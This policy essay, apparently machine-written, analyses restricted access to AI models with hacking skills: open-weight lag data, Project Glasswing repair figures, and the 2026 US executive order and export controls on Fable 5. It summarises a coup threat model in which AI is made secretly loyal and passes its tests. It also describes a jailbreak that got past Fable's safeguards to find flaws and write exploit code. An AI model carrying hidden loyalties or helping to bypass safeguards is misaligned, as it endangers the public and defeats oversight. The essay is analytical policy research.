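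| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber skills of models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
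| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the lag grew after July. AISI also cautioned that its result could not predict how soon an open-weight model would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But K3 averaged only 17 steps, while the leading US models had reached 28.5. In a harder test on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the leading models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

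The lag depends on what the attacker wants to break into. By the end of July, restricting Mythos Preview had lost some of its value for protecting small companies with poor security, but it still kept most attackers from the skill needed to break into a well-maintained browser, which no model they could download had. A success rate of one in ten protects a weak target less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. AISI put the cost of one run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so ten runs would cost less than $500. On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert somebody.

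### Rival developers and thieves

Another company can match a restricted model much sooner than an open-weight developer does. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview had at first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics seized on GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber tests. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". AISI found that the May version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5, but with ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance.

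A rival's closed model undermines a restriction less than published weights do, because the rival can still block dangerous requests and ban users. UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with such safeguards turned off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone with the weights could remove stronger safeguards.

Rivals can also train their models on a restricted model's outputs, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggests this may explain why K3 is so far behind in hacking. One plausible reason is that a model trained on another's answers learns little about subjects the other won't answer questions about. If so, blocking dangerous requests would slow imitators as well as criminals, and giving more customers access to an unblocked model would help both.

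Theft can end a restriction immediately. There is no good public data on how often it happens. If the chance of theft were 2 per cent a month, it would reach about 8 per cent over four months and 13 per cent over seven. Meta learned quickly that LLaMA had leaked because the leaker made it public, but an intelligence service would have strong reason to hide a theft. If it did, defenders would keep planning as if they had several months left.

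### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

The defenders in Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic, which chose them mainly for the reach of their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

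Repairs were much slower in open-source software, where volunteers do a lot of the work. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and published a ledger of what it had disclosed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has followed this ledger. The September figures come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

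| Date in 2026 | Suspected flaws found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers |
| September | 26,153 | 202 in the ledger, but 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |
| 9 November | 37,966 | 217 in the ledger |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, brought the November count of repairs to a wider audience. That count is about 0.6 per cent of everything found, which makes the programme look worse than it was. Only 7,349 findings had reached the ledger by then, so most maintainers had received nothing to repair. Maintainers had repaired 4 per cent of the roughly 5,300 findings left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports. The true share may be higher, since in September the ledger listed fewer than half the repairs on the dashboard.

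The totals may also include many findings that are not serious. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 92 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51 per cent. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

People had become the bottleneck in fixing flaws, because someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report, design a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In contrast, companies repairing their own code with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with around 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits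 AI tools in general, so the total doesn't show how much restricted models contributed.

### What a head start is worth

A simple model shows how the length of a restriction relates to the speed of repair. Suppose every flaw has the same chance of being repaired each month, and the average repair takes *T* months. After a head start of *H* months, the share of flaws repaired is:

share = 1 − exp(−*H*/*T*)

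The values of *T* below are assumptions, while the two values of *H* are the ends of AISI's range for the open-weight lag.

| Head start | *T* = 3 months | *T* = 6 months | *T* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 74% | 49% | 28% |
| 7 months | 90% | 69% | 44% |

If repairs take three months, defenders can repair most of the flaws during even a short restriction. If they take a year, more than half the flaws are still unrepaired when the longer restriction ends.

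Anthropic's May figures give a first estimate of *T*. About six weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers had repaired 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 per cent. *T* would be about five months if Anthropic had sent its reports at a steady rate over those weeks, and about ten months if it had sent them all on the first day.

Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If the flaws had been reported at a steady rate, patching at that speed would have fixed about 68 per cent of them, nearly five times the actual share. The average probably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

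The autumn figures do not fit the model. About 2,100 reported flaws were open in September, and the ledger gained only 15 repairs in the next two months or so, which implies a *T* of more than 20 years. Missing entries probably explain part of this. But the model also assumes that a long queue doesn't delay repairs, and volunteers can repair only a limited number of flaws a month, however many are reported.

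On the dashboard's more generous count, maintainers repaired about 85 flaws a month between April and September. At that rate, they would need about five years to clear the 5,000 or so entries left open in November, and a four-month head start would cover only 7 per cent of them. Doubling either the head start or the number of people doing repairs would double that share, but adding people would not require keeping the model from anyone. Anthropic announced in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and deploying patches.

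A repair protects only those who install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that most attacks use known flaws that organisations haven't patched, often because they must test an update first or shut a system down to install it. If repairs take three months on average and are installed immediately, 74 per cent of systems are protected after four months. If installation takes another two months on average, that share falls to 48 per cent.

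Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In tests reported by Axios, Mythos produced working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Anthropic found that its public models could do this too with their safeguards off, though less often. By October, Epoch had reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox patches into attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A programme that produces thousands of patches can therefore temporarily reduce the safety of a hospital that updates its computers twice a year.

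The number of repairs does not show how many attacks they prevented. VulnCheck knew of real-world attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others before attackers could use them, but attackers ignore most flaws anyway. According to Hackaday, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 were on the US government's list of those known to have been exploited. At that rate, we would expect attacks on about one of the 442, so two cases are not evidence either way about whether Glasswing worked.

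### Risks before release

Limits on outside users do not reduce the risk from models being tested inside a company, such as those behind the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Developers reduce this risk by isolating test systems, monitoring their models and securing the weights.

A longer restriction can also extend the period in which only the developer knows what its model can do. AISI's May tests showed that a model can improve considerably without a new release, since the version that solved both simulations was still called Mythos Preview. Outside evaluators who had tested only the April version would have underestimated it.

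Wide access can help the victims of a breach. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, during OpenAI's breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't.

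GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was several months behind the best closed models but was still useful against an attack by one of OpenAI's models. Defenders may therefore get much of what they need from open-weight models that trail the frontier, which weakens the case for publishing the weights of the most capable models immediately.

### Findings that would favour each side

Further research could narrow the disagreement over how much restriction prevents.

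| What researchers could measure | Result that would favour restriction | Result that would favour wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with current models | AI greatly increases success, especially among people with some training | A trial large enough to detect a doubling finds little difference |
| Attacks on defended networks | Restricted models succeed where open-weight ones fail | Open-weight models do about as well, or all of them fail |
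| Open-weight lag | It is longer than the time needed to repair flaws and install the patches | Attackers have equivalents before most defenders can act |
| Repairs by vetted defenders | They fix serious flaws that people with public models would have missed | People with public models find and fix most of the same flaws |
| Real attacks | Damage rises soon after a capability appears in open weights | Damage does not rise, or wider access to defensive tools reduces it |

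A repeat of the laboratory trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low baseline. That is four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The trial would be expensive, but it would cost far less than training a frontier model.

A short open-weight lag is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because it makes one company's restriction less useful, but a supporter of licensing could also cite it as a reason to restrict open weights as well. Slow repairs could similarly justify either a longer restriction or more help for maintainers. Governments could test such help fairly cheaply by paying the maintainers of some projects to work through their reports and comparing their repair times with those of similar projects.

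## Who controls the gate, and the US intervention of 2026

Restricting a powerful model gives defenders time to repair their software, but it also gives a few people sole use of the model. Jeremy Howard thought these people would gradually accumulate power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the danger could be more sudden, because a small group could use AI to seize a government or to make its hold on one permanent.

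### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

Nobody can take over a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, the commanders of an elite Soviet unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues think AI could remove this protection:

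1. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace many of the people whose cooperation a plotter needs.
2. Those who control the AI could make it loyal to themselves. A head of state could openly order military systems to obey him alone. An executive could hide a similar loyalty in a model that passes its tests, and ministries and armies might then adopt it.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to the skills most useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. If AI speeds up AI research, a company with a small lead could soon have a very large one.
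4. These people could then take power by force, or remove the checks on an office they already hold.

No model in 2026 can replace an army or a civil service, so the argument concerns later systems. Giving 50 companies a hacking model for a few months is far from step 4. But every access restriction creates the situation in step 3 on a small scale, and the officials and companies who control access to hacking tools now will probably still control access when models can do much more.

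Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, search the models for hidden loyalties, protect them from tampering and record how company staff use them. They want governments to require military AI to obey the law. They also want several parties to have access to advanced capabilities and to information about them, so that no president or executive can use those capabilities unobserved.

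The quickest way to end exclusive access is to publish a model's weights, but that would also equip terrorists, criminals and would-be dictators in other countries. It might not even prevent a coup, since a government has police, prisons and far more computing power than dissidents do.

Adding overseers is safer than adding users, because it can make abuse less likely without giving anyone else the model. Suppose an abuse needs the consent of three people who decide independently, and each has a one-in-ten chance of consenting. The chance that all three consent is one in a thousand, compared with one in ten if a single person decides. This protection depends on the overseers being able to refuse without losing their jobs. If one of the three can dismiss the other two, the risk rises back towards one in ten.

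### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

A supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Department of Defense over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law on such risks mainly concerns adversaries who might sabotage equipment or hide unwanted functions in it, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. In early July, the firm expected Anthropic's lawsuit to be resolved by late summer or autumn.

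The department had a serious point. A commander can't ask a company's permission in the middle of an operation, and a supplier that could switch off a military system during a battle would hold a worrying amount of power. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. American agencies can already buy data about citizens from commercial brokers, and AI makes it much easier to search all of it.

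Anthropic's refusal worked a little like the Soviet commanders' refusals, except that the department could turn to another supplier. One company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse, and penalising the first company discourages the others from doing so. Mondaq adds that the government proposed contract terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys without restriction. Such terms would stop suppliers from setting their own limits and would not replace those limits with any other check.

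### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee, describes the underlying concern that models can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the NSA use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and whether to work with officials to select those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's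 *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing such models. This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later clause preserves all the powers that agencies already have by law. These include the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which it used against Anthropic ten days later.

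### Eighteen days of export controls

The controls applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, but not to Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | A set of US organisations, with government approval |
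| 1 July, the day after the controls ended | The general public | Approved organisations, with talks continuing on wider access |

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. According to Mondaq, it had 90 minutes to comply. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported that night.

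The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic called the finding narrow. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said that this standard, applied across the industry, would halt nearly all new releases. It did not object to government power over releases as such, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills now before Congress would create a statutory process.

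Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 on 26 June. He wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's work with the government had brought "significant progress". Accounts differ on who got access. Anthropic referred to a set of US organisations, DW to a small group of American cybersecurity firms, and *Fable's return and fallout* to select government organisations. Without a published list, outsiders couldn't tell which account was right.

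Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, releasing the company from a licensing requirement four weeks after the president had disclaimed any new one. His letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, stated that "a license is no longer required" to export the models.

### How strong was the security case?

Officials had good reason to worry, because a bypass that worked broadly would have given anyone with a Fable account the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. On a Friday evening, officials could not be sure how much Amazon's technique would unlock. Waiting to find out risked irreversible harm, such as an attack on a water system, whereas they could lift a suspension the following week.

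That is a fair argument for a short emergency halt, but it weakened as people tested the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws. All eight other models the company tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk.

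Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A public statement from CAISI would be better evidence than Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

Accounts also differ on what happened before the directive. The blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report that the Trump adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic had heard about the technique but thought it too minor to fix.

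The government got a real change in the safeguards. A new classifier later blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions, which would have helped here:

- How much does the technique add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
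- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can somebody find out about it?

According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique scores very low on the first question, so officials might have asked for a fix and left the model running. Anthropic drew up these criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, all of which have a stake in keeping models on sale, so a government using the criteria should set the threshold for a shutdown itself.

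### Reasons, evidence and appeal

According to Anthropic, the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern. Some secrecy was reasonable, because publishing a working bypass would have encouraged people to use it. But officials could have explained what kind of capability they feared and how much of it justified a recall. The secrecy failed Dennis Thompson's test, since the public could not have debated a rule it had not seen. The NSA's tests are classified, and the order lets officials share results with developers only "as appropriate".

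Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A lawsuit would have been difficult, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which courts usually review agency decisions. A company can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider, but in court it generally has to show that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The order of 2 June creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose review ran past 30 days could not use it to make officials finish.

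One affected customer, the legal technology company Legion, sued over the directive after its Canadian teams lost access, according to Mondaq. Once the controls ended, the government could argue that there was nothing left for a court to decide. Judges can still hear such a case if the same thing is likely to happen again, but a company that has regained access has less reason to pay for a lawsuit. A series of short controls could therefore do a lot of damage without a court ruling on them.

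### Nationality as a test

Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, or a "deemed export". The usual rules exempt permanent residents and refugees, but Anthropic mentions no such exemption in its account of the directive.

Nationality was a poor guide to the danger. A bypass works equally well for an American criminal, and an intelligence service can open an account in an American's name. The directive also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to repair the safeguards. The department probably chose nationality because it could use export controls to restrict foreigners' access, but had no general authority to recall an unsafe AI model.

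The effects may last longer than the controls did. Mondaq notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship information, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. If companies adopt these checks widely, the government could apply the next restriction without shutting out Americans. That would reduce the disruption, but it would also remove the main domestic pressure to end a restriction quickly, because the foreigners still shut out can't vote in American elections.

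### About 20 partners for GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and released it to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part.

Other accounts give officials a larger role. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes the same phrase from a memo Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's staff, and puts the number of partners at about 20, none of them named. The White House has denied reports that officials approved lists of partners.

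The difference may matter less than it seems, because an official who only receives a list can still object to a name on it, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for a wider release will probably remove that name. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to the process because this looked like the best route to broad availability within weeks, and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

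Park attributes the arrangement directly to the executive order, but officials had not yet designed the voluntary framework the order called for, which was due by 1 August according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). So in June, officials were helping to decide, without published criteria, who received a frontier model. They could have excluded a newspaper that had criticised the president, or a state that was suing him, and no outsider could have known. There is no evidence that they did. Publishing the names, or at least the criteria and the number of refusals, would make it easier to believe that no one was excluded for such reasons.

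### From the June order to the December deadlines

The June order also told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. This could relieve the volunteers who struggled with Anthropic's reports, if it sends them fewer duplicates and more finished patches. But a central list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker. The NSA, which helps run the project, has the same conflict of interest as it would in reviewing models. Requiring the clearinghouse to report every flaw to the software's maker would reduce that conflict.

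Anthropic agreed to take part as one of several commitments it made when the controls ended. It also promised officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. DW reports that Lutnick made such cooperation part of the terms for lifting the controls. *Fable 5 is back* objects that the government can now be involved when Anthropic builds its models. More testing by officials is probably good for safety, but Anthropic was in no position to bargain over the terms after losing its main product for 18 days.

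In late September Trump and six companies signed a wider, voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI, and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

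MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force has until 1 February 2027, a period of 120 days, to make recommendations, and is considering compulsory incident reports. Clayton was responding partly to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulatory body. Clayton once chaired the US securities regulator, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. That body can fine and expel brokers, but its power comes from a law that requires most of them to join.

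On 3 December the Force met the companies and agreed dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, and a committee of each board should have met to review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the companies face no penalty for missing the dates.

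These arrangements mostly address AI that misbehaves, and do much less about people who misuse their control over it.

| Safeguard against a coup | Nearest arrangement in early December 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse to help anyone seize power | Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids this | Anthropic can rewrite the constitution |
| Auditors search for hidden loyalties | The accord's auditors assess whether systems work as their designers intended | A model that its designers made secretly loyal would be working as they intended |
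| Several independent parties oversee access | The Force has four leaders from different agencies | Trump chose all four for their posts, and the Force reports to him and his chief of staff |
| People outside the project know what the models can do | The NSA tests cyber capabilities | The tests are classified |

Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the other three leaders. One is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had objected to Anthropic's limits on military use. His place on the Force means that a company that refuses a military request may later be supervised by the official it refused, though it doesn't show that the Force will treat Anthropic unfairly. An overseer the president could not dismiss, such as a congressional committee with its own technical staff, would add more protection than a fifth member of the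 Force.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government has restricted foreigners' access to software before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, spread abroad over the internet, federal investigators investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Companies could generally export only weaker products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found the key to a protected message in eight days by trying possible values on computers at the institutions where he worked.

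Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, sued for the right to publish encryption code. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. Some of the damage outlasted the controls, because programmers had built support for the weak keys into widely used software. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using those keys.

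This precedent fits open-weight models quite well because anyone can copy both kinds of software, foreign developers make substitutes, and restricting American products sends customers to those substitutes. It also has an awkward similarity to the June controls, since foreign businesses learned from both that Washington could limit how good their American software was.

The comparison with encryption fits a hosted model badly. Zimmermann could not recall PGP, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours. One programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, whereas a frontier model needs an enormous number of chips. Restricting a new model can therefore at least limit access for a few months, until open-weight developers catch up. Encryption also mainly protects its users, while a hacking model can be used for defense or attack. Bernstein's victory is a doubtful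 guide for AI companies too, because readable source code is more obviously speech than billions of unreadable numbers or a paid service that runs on them.

The encryption dispute offers a better lesson about secrecy. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review encryption policy. Thirteen of its 16 committee members had security clearances and received secret briefings. In 1996 the committee reported that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified material. Officials could test that conclusion on AI by publishing the capabilities that make the government call a model "covered" while keeping the NSA's hacking tests secret. A developer might then try to keep a model just below the threshold, but would struggle to tell how close it was without the tests.
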